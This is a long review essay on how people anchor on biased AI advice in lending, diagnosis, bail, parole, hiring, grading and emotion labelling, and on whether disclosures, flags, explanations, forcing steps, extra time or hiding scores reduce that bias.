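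Other research on warnings is just as mixed. Vicente and Matute report that Vered and colleagues told people about an AI's limitations and likely sources of error, but people still followed its wrong advice. Gaba and colleagues found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. An outdated disclosure could therefore do harm by reducing trust in a model that is now fair.

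None of these participants had medical training, but professionals may not do better. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's errors for themselves. The AI wrongly labelled patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. The physicians trusted the labels and didn't use the available information to override them. In the second experiment, they also didn't realise that the treatment was useless. This error resembles a group gap, because the AI reported a nonexistent difference between two kinds of patient.

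A disclosure might have helped these physicians, but there is little evidence on whether disclosures help clinicians. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study in which explanations of an AI's predictions didn't keep its bias from affecting clinicians' diagnoses. Explaining one prediction is different from disclosing error rates for men and women. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have given clinicians error rates by patient group and then compared their diagnoses across those groups.

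### Court-ordered warnings and bail

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's cautions about risk scores are among the few disclosures that a court has required. When the court ruled in 2016, law professor Danielle Citron warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). The small COMPAS experiment described earlier found that the caution about race had no clear effect on accuracy.

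Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran a much larger test in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar experience. The test used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The court's warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. People also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

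The researchers then tried to make the warnings work. They rewrote them in plain language, added that the machine's predictions weren't very accurate, and tested people who hadn't first made their own decision. They also used more cases of violent crime. The results stayed essentially the same. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect at best.

People became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers combined feedback and payment with strong graphical warnings. But they mostly stopped following it in cases where it was closer to the truth, which is worse than if they had discounted good and bad advice equally.

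The warnings may have changed estimates but not decisions because, as with the COMPAS scores, a rating can shift without changing a yes-or-no answer. The result matches the loan experiment, where some people who learned about the bias thought less of the AI but made much the same decisions as before. An organisation that tests a disclosure by asking staff whether they trust the tool less could easily conclude that the disclosure works, even if their decisions barely change. But these bail results combine all defendants, so they don't show whether the warning about race changed how people treated black defendants.

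### Parole and the number of decisions

The most positive recent result comes from an experiment on parole. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) conclude that a visual disclosure of an AI's bias made people's decisions fairer to black people and to women. The 48 participants were Americans without legal expertise, split equally among black men, black women, white men and white women.

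Participants saw profiles of parole candidates and decided whether to grant each one parole. Each profile included a photograph, personal details and a criminal history from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each history into four versions, one for each combination of race and sex, so that no group had a worse record than another. Any average difference in how participants treated the groups would therefore reflect bias rather than criminal history.

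Every participant made parole decisions with no AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation". This explanation was a chart with a red line showing the size and direction of the AI's overall racial bias and bars showing how much each piece of information contributed to that bias. The average gap between a participant's parole denial rates for black and white candidates fell from 27.1 points without AI to 18.8 with the recommendation alone and 14.4 with the chart added.

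However, people made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, because each condition needed more cases than the last to cover every combination of recommendation and chart. The researchers measured each person's gap as an absolute difference, ignoring which group came off worse, so that opposite biases wouldn't cancel out across participants. An absolute gap tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer.

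A calculation that isn't in the paper shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that someone decides every case by tossing a coin. This person has no racial bias, but with four black and four white candidates they will sometimes deny parole to three of one group and one of the other, which is a gap of 50 points. Chance gaps like this can't cancel out, because the measure ignores their direction. With n candidates of each race, the average gap is

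C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For n = 4 this is 70/256, or 27.3 points. Doubling the number of decisions reduces it by almost 30%.

The table compares the reported gaps, in percentage points, with those that coin tosses would produce. The last two rows count only candidates who later reoffended. There were half as many of them, so chance produces larger gaps in those rows.

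| Average absolute gap | No AI (8 decisions) | AI (16) | AI and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials by race, reported | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Denials by sex, reported | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Denials by race or sex, coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Reoffenders denied parole, by race, reported | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Reoffenders denied parole, by race, coin tosses | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |

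The reported racial gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would give. Participants were right about 60% of the time, so they weren't deciding at random, but the number of decisions alone could still explain the whole improvement. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, but that doesn't solve this problem, because the condition with the chart always had the most decisions.

Daish and colleagues considered the problem before they ran the study. They report that, in a simulation with synthetic data, the variability from the different numbers of decisions was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, unless they tested something other than the average size of the absolute gap.

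The measure is also poor at detecting real bias. Someone who denied parole to 55% of black candidates and 45% of white candidates in the long run would have an expected gap of 28.4 points over eight decisions, only about one point more than someone who decided by flipping a fair coin. The researchers could check their result with their existing data by drawing eight decisions per person from each condition, balanced in the same way, and recalculating the gaps.

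The AI also had no bias for participants to inherit. It recommended granting and denying parole equally often for every combination of race, sex and eventual outcome, so its advice was fair to both races but right only half the time. The charts showed randomly generated bias figures, half of them high and half low, so participants who tried to correct for a "highly biased" recommendation were adjusting for bias that didn't exist.

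Daish and colleagues designed the study this way to separate people's own bias from bias they picked up from the AI. The chart could still have made people fairer by reminding them of their own prejudices. But a fairness disclosure is supposed to provide a different benefit, and a general reminder about racial bias might be a simpler way to make people aware of their prejudices.

The chart also did not clearly change how much people relied on the AI. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the recommendations were balanced, someone who ignored them would agree with half by chance. If participants copied the AI on some cases and ignored it on the rest, they copied it on about 18% of cases without the chart and 13% with it, so the AI had little influence even without the chart.

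Many participants also misread the chart. Even after an introductory video, they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Ease-of-use ratings for the system fell from 73 to 65 out of 100 when the chart was added.

One other improvement seems to support the chart. When participants denied parole, the candidate had reoffended an average of 45% of the time without AI, 53% with AI and 63% with the chart. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The 45% average is odd because half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right about more than half of all cases must also have been right about more than half of their denials. It suggests that people who denied parole to very few candidates had a large effect on the average, and small numbers of denials are most common when there are only eight decisions.

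### What made a disclosure useful

The experiments differ in what people learned about the tool, including whether they learned which group the bias affected and in which direction. They also differ in whether people could recognise a wrong answer on their own.

| Decision | Information about the tool | Group and direction included? | Could people spot an error themselves? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
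| Loan, gender visible | Women's acceptance is 65% of men's | Yes | Not from one application | More women accepted if people had bar charts, but no significant gain in parity |
| Loan, college visible | The same, sometimes with a guide to women's colleges | Yes | Not from one application | Better parity, but only with bar charts |
| Diagnosis | Error rate or general warning | No, and the bias didn't involve groups | Yes, with a simple rule | Usually fewer errors, but far from none |
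| Bail | The court's cautions | Partly: possible bias against minorities, but no size | No | No change in decisions |
| Parole | Chart of simulated racial bias | Yes | No, and the advice wasn't biased | No clear evidence either way |

Being able to spot the error seems to matter more than a detailed disclosure. The diagnosis warnings were vague, but they reminded people to apply a rule that gave the right answer. The loan disclosure was precise but had no clear effect without charts. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would keep the task and disclosure the same and vary only how easily people could check the answer.

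Naming the group and the direction of the bias is probably necessary when people can't check the answer, because otherwise they don't know whom to correct for. But it isn't enough, because a statistic about a group doesn't show which individual decisions are wrong. In the loan experiment, accepting one more woman out of five would have given equal rates, but participants judged applicants one at a time without seeing the whole pool, so they had no good way to choose which woman to accept.

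The bar charts supplied some of the missing information by showing when an applicant's women's college had lowered their prediction, and the disclosure gave people a reason to ignore that part of it. The disclosure alone helped little, and the charts alone did harm.

An emotion recognition tool could offer something similar for each face. Next to an anger score of 60, it could show that the same muscle movements usually receive a score of 50 on faces of another race. The labeller would then know the direction and size of the likely error for that face and wouldn't have to apply a general statistic from memory. No published study seems to have tested this, and it would require the same measurements of expressions that developers need to correct the score.

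## Changing how and when the score is shown

With a note beside each score, the labeller would still have to correct for the bias. Most other designs require less of people because they reword, delay or omit the machine's advice so that it has less influence in the first place. In the anchoring formula, this means lowering the anchor weight w, usually for every group alike.

The table lists the main changes researchers have tried. Only the first two experimental programmes used advice biased against a demographic group. None of these experiments used emotion scores, so applying their results to emotion recognition takes some guesswork.

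| Change | Task and participants | Was the advice biased against a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a concern instead of recommending an action | Emergency calls, 954 people | Yes, by race and religion |
| Explain each recommendation | Short biographies, 600 people; rental bids, 459 people | Yes, by gender; by race |
| Ask for the person's own judgement first | Meals, 199 people; X-rays of dogs, 19 radiologists | No |
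| Make people wait for the advice, or click to see it | Meals, the same 199 people | No |
| Give more time for doubtful cases | Students' results, 47 and 479 people | No |
| Change the order of the items | Product reviews, 90 people | No, there was no advice |

### Flags instead of recommendations

The best evidence that presentation affects demographic bias comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American,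 and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group decided without advice. The others had advice from an AI that either treated everyone equally or suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some saw a direct recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", whenever the AI would have recommended calling the police, and no flag otherwise.

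The table shows the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary didn't mention. A value of 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Advice | African-American, clinicians | African-American, non-experts | Muslim, clinicians | Muslim, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
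| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54* | 1.55* | 1.49* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

People showed significant bias when they received biased recommendations, but not when they received biased flags or decided alone. Clinical experience made little difference. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made people more cautious, so Adam and colleagues don't rule out that participants had biases of their own.

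The evidence for the advantage of flags over recommendations is stronger for religion than for race. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that biased recommendations and biased flags had significantly different effects on the gap for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, the difference is in the same direction but isn't significant in either group alone.

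The flags seem to have worked because people ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among non-experts. A biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 and 0.99, neither statistically distinguishable from no effect. Non-experts also ignored the unbiased flags, so they lost any help those could have given. Clinicians did respond to unbiased flags, though less than to unbiased recommendations (odds multiplied by 1.6, compared with 2.7).

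Clinicians may have followed the fair flags and rejected the unfair ones, which would be encouraging, but the difference between their responses to the two is only borderline significant (p is about 0.05 by the same rough calculation), and non-experts showed nothing similar. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police more often overall.

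People may use their own judgement more when they see a flag because a flag doesn't include a recommended action. Accepting a recommendation to call the police finishes the task, but someone who sees a flag for violence still has to consider whether the man in this call seems violent, and can check the summary. Another possible explanation is that people with flags saw less advice, since nothing appeared when the AI favoured medical help.

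If the first explanation is right, the same emotion score could act as a flag for one reviewer and a recommendation for another. A recruiter deciding whom to interview could treat "anger: 60" as one consideration among several, but for a labeller rating anger, it is already an answer. A flag for the labeller would describe the evidence, such as a lowered brow or pressed lips, without naming an emotion. This might also reduce the racial gap, if the software measures muscle movements equally well on all faces.

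### Explanations of individual recommendations

An explanation shows which features led the machine to its answer. It is meant to help people notice when the machine has relied on something improper, such as gender, and overrule it. In the loan experiment described earlier, bar charts of this kind made decisions less fair, but adding a disclosure offset the harm. Two larger experiments tested explanations without a disclosure.

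Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI was wrong about six of them, always in line with stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. There were two versions of the AI, one using words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other using words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The researchers chose biographies on which both versions gave the same answer, so all participants received identical recommendations.

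Explanations didn't make people more accurate. They were right 59% of the time without highlighting, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted. When people saw gendered words, they rated the AI as much less fair (2.5 against 3.5 on a five-point scale) and overruled it more often, but they overruled good and bad advice alike. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article by Gallaga from the University of Texas, puts the difference in overruling at 4.5 percentage points.

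The gap between men and women changed anyway. Without explanations, people mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. Gendered highlighting cut this gap from about 19 points to just under 10, while job-related highlighting widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap narrowed because people made different errors, not fewer. They mistook women professors for teachers less often, but men professors slightly more often.

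Uniform discounting could explain much of this improvement. The AI misclassified three of the four women professors as teachers but none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. Only two of its 14 recommendations went against the stereotype. In a set like this, almost any increase in overruling narrows the gap, even if people can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

The result for job-related words is more worrying, because people trusted the same biased advice more when the explanation looked respectable. Explanations of emotion scores would probably look respectable too, since software that highlighted the parts of a face behind an anger score would mark the brow or the mouth even if skin colour had affected the score.

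Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found that explanations can widen a racial gap even when they show the AI's use of race. Their 459 participants played travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York, using real Airbnb listings. They earned half of whatever they saved from the client's budget, but nothing if they bid less than the host's asking price. The best strategy was therefore to guess the asking price and bid exactly that. Most participants first made ten bids with an AI's estimate of the price, then ten without it. A control group made all its bids without the AI.

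One AI was trained to give similar estimates for Black and white hosts. The other could use race and gave Black hosts lower estimates. For some participants, colours showed how much each detail, including the host's race, had raised or lowered the estimate.

With the high-bias AI, the typical participant bid 8.2% of the client's budget less to Black hosts than to white hosts, or about $16 less on a $200 budget. With the low-bias AI, the difference was 0.4%. For two nearly identical listings with hosts of different races, explanations increased the typical gap in bids from zero to 3.6% of the budget.

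Wang and colleagues also calculated a measure very close to the anchor weight by comparing each bid with the average bid of people working alone. When the AI's estimate was lower than that average, the high-bias AI influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts, by about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means copying the AI. People were therefore anchoring selectively in the wrong direction, relying on the tool more where it was unfair. The explanations seemed to strengthen this tendency, although the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

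Wang and colleagues suspect that participants took the AI's bias for a real pattern in the market. Participants had some reason to do so, since Black hosts in the data charged $135 on average and white hosts $162 for comparable listings. Their pay also depended on guessing prices correctly, so an explanation such as "this host is Black, so the price is lower" could have seemed useful. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about cases where everyone agrees that race should make no difference.

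Once the AI was removed, the gap was no longer significant in any group. In Vicente and Matute's diagnosis experiments, by contrast, people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Wang and colleagues point out that ten bids without feedback may be too few for people to learn a bias. A labeller who has seen thousands of scores may not recover as easily.

These results are consistent with the review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which describes many experiments in which explanations failed to help people tell good advice from bad, and many in which explanations made people worse at it.

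### Judging first, waiting or clicking

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt habitual thinking. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

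Some people saw the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. Others were given one of three forcing steps. They had to decide for themselves first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image, or click a button if they wanted the advice. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. It combines the three forcing steps because they didn't differ significantly. The last row isn't in the paper, but is an approximate calculation from the other two.

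| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing steps made people more than three times as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but they still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI. They apparently also used the AI's correct advice less, so their overall score hardly changed. People again seem to have discounted the advice uniformly, whether it was right or wrong. That could still be worthwhile for fairness if a tool's errors fall mostly on one group, but the experiment didn't test this because its decisions were about meals, not people.

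The extra effort slightly lowered satisfaction. People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The people who liked and trusted the system most also did worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that asks labellers which interface they prefer could end up choosing the one that protects them least from the AI's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the same idea to AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much interruption can overload people and lower their performance.

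Buçinca and colleagues found that on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the steps significantly helped only people who enjoy mental effort. On finding the ingredient, which is closer to labelling, the steps helped people about equally whether or not they enjoy mental effort.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the score is the most popular of these ideas, and the one Green favoured. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's results and could revise it.

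The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's flags. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they adopted it about 5% of the time. As a result, they confirmed 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among those who saw the flags from the start. On the clearest findings, judging first improved accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and reduced it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are rough estimates because so few radiologists took part.

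The study also allows an estimate of the effect of a flag, a red triangle that appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among those who judged first, the jump was 15 points, and the triangles can have caused very little of it because these radiologists hardly revised anything. So the triangle probably added about 13 points. This supports the idea that flags are easy to ignore only when they answer a different question from the one the person is answering. Here the flag and the radiologist's report both indicated whether a finding was present.

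Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's output took no longer than the others, at about 190 seconds per image. But they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Fogliato and colleagues had expected people to weigh the AI's view against their own, but most seem to have stuck with their first judgment. An organisation that gets this result is paying for a tool that has almost no effect on decisions.

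Labellers who rate emotions on a scale might revise more, because they can move part of the way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with those they made after seeing an AI's figure, and found an average weight on the AI's advice of 0.51, a shift of about half the distance to its figure. Making a first rating does not rule out anchoring if labellers can still move their final rating halfway to the score.

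Judging first preserves the labeller's independence, but it also preserves their own demographic bias. Nor does it stop people from learning the tool's bias over time, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did even though they always answered first.

### More time for doubtful cases

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, more time should help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports two experiments on this, in which people predicted, with AI assistance, whether students would pass a course. In the first, 47 people had between 10 and 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions, for students whom participants should have been able to judge themselves. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other predictions, extra time made no visible difference. *Stuck on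 Suggestions* similarly reports stronger anchoring under time stress.

Because time is limited in practice, the second experiment, with 479 people, gave participants 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. Some participants also learned whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The table shows how often people were right.

| Group | All students | Students on whom the AI was unsure and wrong |
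|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds each | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds each | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with its confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people extra time alone barely helped. Also showing them the AI's confidence helped on the cases where they most needed help, though they still did 18 points worse than people without an AI. No group saw the confidence without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the time contributed to that improvement. None of the groups with an AI did better overall than people working alone.

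The longer pauses may also have taught people to distrust the AI in general. Those who got extra time without being told why agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups whose time didn't depend on its confidence.

(The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when it was really right about 60% of the time, so some of what they call anchoring may have been misplaced trust.)

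For emotion scores, the main difficulty is that a tool's confidence may be unrelated to its fairness. Software that has learned to classify black faces as angry could do so with high confidence. A labelling platform would have to use an audit to decide when to slow labellers down, for example on slight smiles if contempt scores are skewed there. It would also need to explain the pause, or labellers might conclude that the tool is bad at everything.

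### Changing the order

People also anchor on their own recent decisions. After a run of furious faces, a mildly annoyed one may look calm. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) looked for such effects in 26,174 ratings by 117 reviewers of applicants to a US graduate programme. They then tested a remedy on 90 crowdworkers, who read product reviews one after another and said whether the product interested them. An algorithm estimated how strongly each worker's recent decisions were influencing them and chose the next review to counteract that influence.

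Agreement with the "right" answer, which was the star rating another customer had given the product, rose by about 7% compared with a random order. A much simpler rule that alternated strong and weak items raised agreement by about 3%. But another customer's rating is an odd standard for whether a crowdworker is interested in the product.

The measure of bias has a problem too. Echterhoff and colleagues used the correlation between a person's current decision and the number of decisions since their last positive one. This correlation moved from −0.22 to between −0.15 and −0.19, but showing a strong item after several weak ones will shift it anyway, because people tend to approve strong items, so the change doesn't prove that anyone's judgement became more independent.

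Reordering faces can't remove a tool's racial gap, because each face keeps the same score. It addresses a separate source of error, the order of the faces, which could add to the gap. If a platform sorted faces by anger score and the scores were too high for black people, labellers would see a disproportionate number of black faces among those scored angriest. Shuffling the faces would prevent that with no downside. The reordering algorithm is harder to justify, because it needs a model that can already roughly predict the right answers. In emotion labelling, that model would probably be the tool whose scores are in doubt.

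### Showing several scores, or none

Rhue's three emotion tools often disagreed about the same face. A labeller who saw all three scores would know the answer was uncertain and would have no single number to anchor on. If labellers anchor on the average score, the gap they absorb is the weight w times the average of the tools' gaps. With gaps of 10, 8 and 0 points and a weight of 0.4, they would absorb 2.4 points, compared with 4 points from the worst tool alone.

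This works only to the extent that the tools have different biases, as the two in Rhue's 2018 audit did. Three tools trained on similar labels could all make the same error, and people may give more weight to three matching scores than to one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies this pressure to conform. Its participants predict something about a person from a profile, see advice from one or more AIs in turn, and then decide again. The study is about accuracy and conformity, not bias against groups.

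Hiding the score is the only change that reliably brings its immediate influence to zero. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the meal experiment, immediate advice raised people's success by about 32 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 41 points when it was wrong. Given those effects, showing the advice improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 44% of the time. With a forcing step, the limit rises to about 55%.

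The limit should be lower for emotions, because people read faces much better than they guess carbohydrates and so have less to gain from advice. A platform whose tool was as poor at recognizing anger as the models in AIMultiple's test would do better to hide its anger scores, even if it kept showing scores for happiness.

None of these experiments hid the advice only for the groups or cases where the tool was unfair, which would have come closest to selective anchoring. They gave or withheld advice regardless of unfairness, which may be why participants in so many of them discounted it uniformly.

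## Evidence from professionals and real decisions

Clinicians in the crisis hotline experiment followed biased recommendations much as non-experts did, but the calls were invented. In real cases, recruiters, judges and child welfare workers often depart from a tool's advice, which sometimes narrows the gap between groups and sometimes widens it. It is hard to tell how much the tool influenced their decisions.

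### Recruiters

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared three ways of finding job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of over 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of these vacancies.

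Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers used candidates' self-reported gender where it was available. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in September 2021, so they inferred it from first names for newer candidates. In a test, this method could classify 94.5% of people, and those classifications were almost always correct.

They measured fairness by demographic parity, as in the loan experiment. Here, that means women's chance of reaching each stage divided by men's, among all the CVs available that month. In the table, the "top of the AI's list" contains as many candidates as the recruiter contacted for that vacancy.

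| Stage | Manual search only | AI list only (all vacancies) | AI list, then manual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommended candidates | – | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Top of the AI's list | – | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Viewed by the recruiter | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| Clicked on | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |

The ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Kaya and Bogers conclude that more deliberation leads to fairer lists, and suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. Recruiters could do this even with gender hidden, because a CV can contain clues to it. But if the women in the search results were better matches for the vacancies than the men, any competent selection would raise the ratio, even a quick one.

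The combined route produced the most even lists. The text of the paper puts its advantage over manual search at 0.063, but the table implies 0.041. (The larger figure matches a different comparison, between manual searches with and without the AI's list beforehand.)

Even the smaller advantage may have little to do with the AI, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. Comparing the AI's own lists gives a rough check, which isn't in the paper. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used it and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. Recruiters had almost no influence on these figures, so the difference of 0.03 must come mainly from the vacancies. The same calculation for all 100 recommended candidates gives a difference of nearly 0.05. The mix of vacancies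 could therefore explain most or all of the 0.041 advantage.

The recruiters didn't just copy the AI. The candidates they contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the top of the list. When they then searched manually, the ratio was 0.876, so there is no sign that seeing the list had led them to favour men. However, if a recruiter has already picked several suitable men from the AI's list, a larger share of the suitable people left to find will be women. This could raise the manual-search ratio without any change in the recruiter's judgement.

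The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. A search for a plumber will mostly turn up men, because men wrote 85% of the CVs in that category. Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women within 87 job categories, and found that recruiters favoured men in 85% of them. These included childcare, where most of the CVs came from women but the ratio was 0.73. For executive management it was 1.39, in favour of women. Kaya and Bogers don't split these figures by route, which would have been a much better test of whether the AI's list helped.

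### Experts marking students' work

Recruiters may have resisted the AI because they were good at their jobs, or because ignoring it had no consequences for them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested expertise more directly in a preregistered experiment. Education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

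When the mark was too harsh, the experts' own marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it. The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient. The experts seem to have considered the AI more capable and more responsible when it was harsh, and these perceptions statistically explain over half of the effect. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomised the labels but not the perceptions.

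The experts therefore still gave extra weight to an AI's wrong answer. The 22% is only the effect of the label, not the total effect of the wrong marks on the experts. The "fairness gap" that Goulas and colleagues report is the distance between a mark and the correct one, not a difference between demographic groups. Experts in this study were more reluctant to correct a harsh error when it came from an AI. If this carries over to emotion scores, people would show the same reluctance to correct an inflated anger score, which is also a harsh error.

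### Judges

Kentucky's bail judges had access to risk ratings for some time before anyone recommended how to use them. The ratings came from a checklist that added points for things such as earlier failures to appear in court. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so Albright (2024) could use them as a comparison group in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

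The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%, though judges still overrode the recommendation in about half the cases. The effect on release was smaller, presumably because many defendants had already been paying bail and going home. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points.

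The overrides also widened the racial gap. Before the law, judges granted bail without money to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same risk score, but it raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get bail without money, compared with the 3.3 points that differences in risk scores would have produced if judges had always followed the recommendation.

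Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. Once Albright accounted for this, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Telling each judge about racial bias in the tool would not address this gap, because it came mainly from which judges followed the recommendation and where they worked.

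The 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves out the racial analysis and focuses on why judges responded to the recommendation. They already had the ratings, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Albright thinks it protected them from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say that the state recommended it. If so, a professional may follow a tool because doing so is safer for them, without trusting it or anchoring on it.

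*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges sentencing people in Virginia also responded to risk scores, but systematically deviated from the associated recommendations. Public safety did not detectably improve, and incarceration did not fall. The abstract of a 2019 version adds that judges were more likely to follow recommendations of leniency for white defendants. Another early version found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if experience made people stop checking.

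The best-designed court study is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, without using race or gender. Court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing it didn't significantly change how often they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people, either overall or by race or gender. Ignoring the tool may often have been sensible. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the tool tended to be harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. On its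 own, the tool also made more errors than a judge without it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases but only one judge. The trial therefore can't show how judges in general respond, and Albright's results suggest that differences between judges matter a lot.

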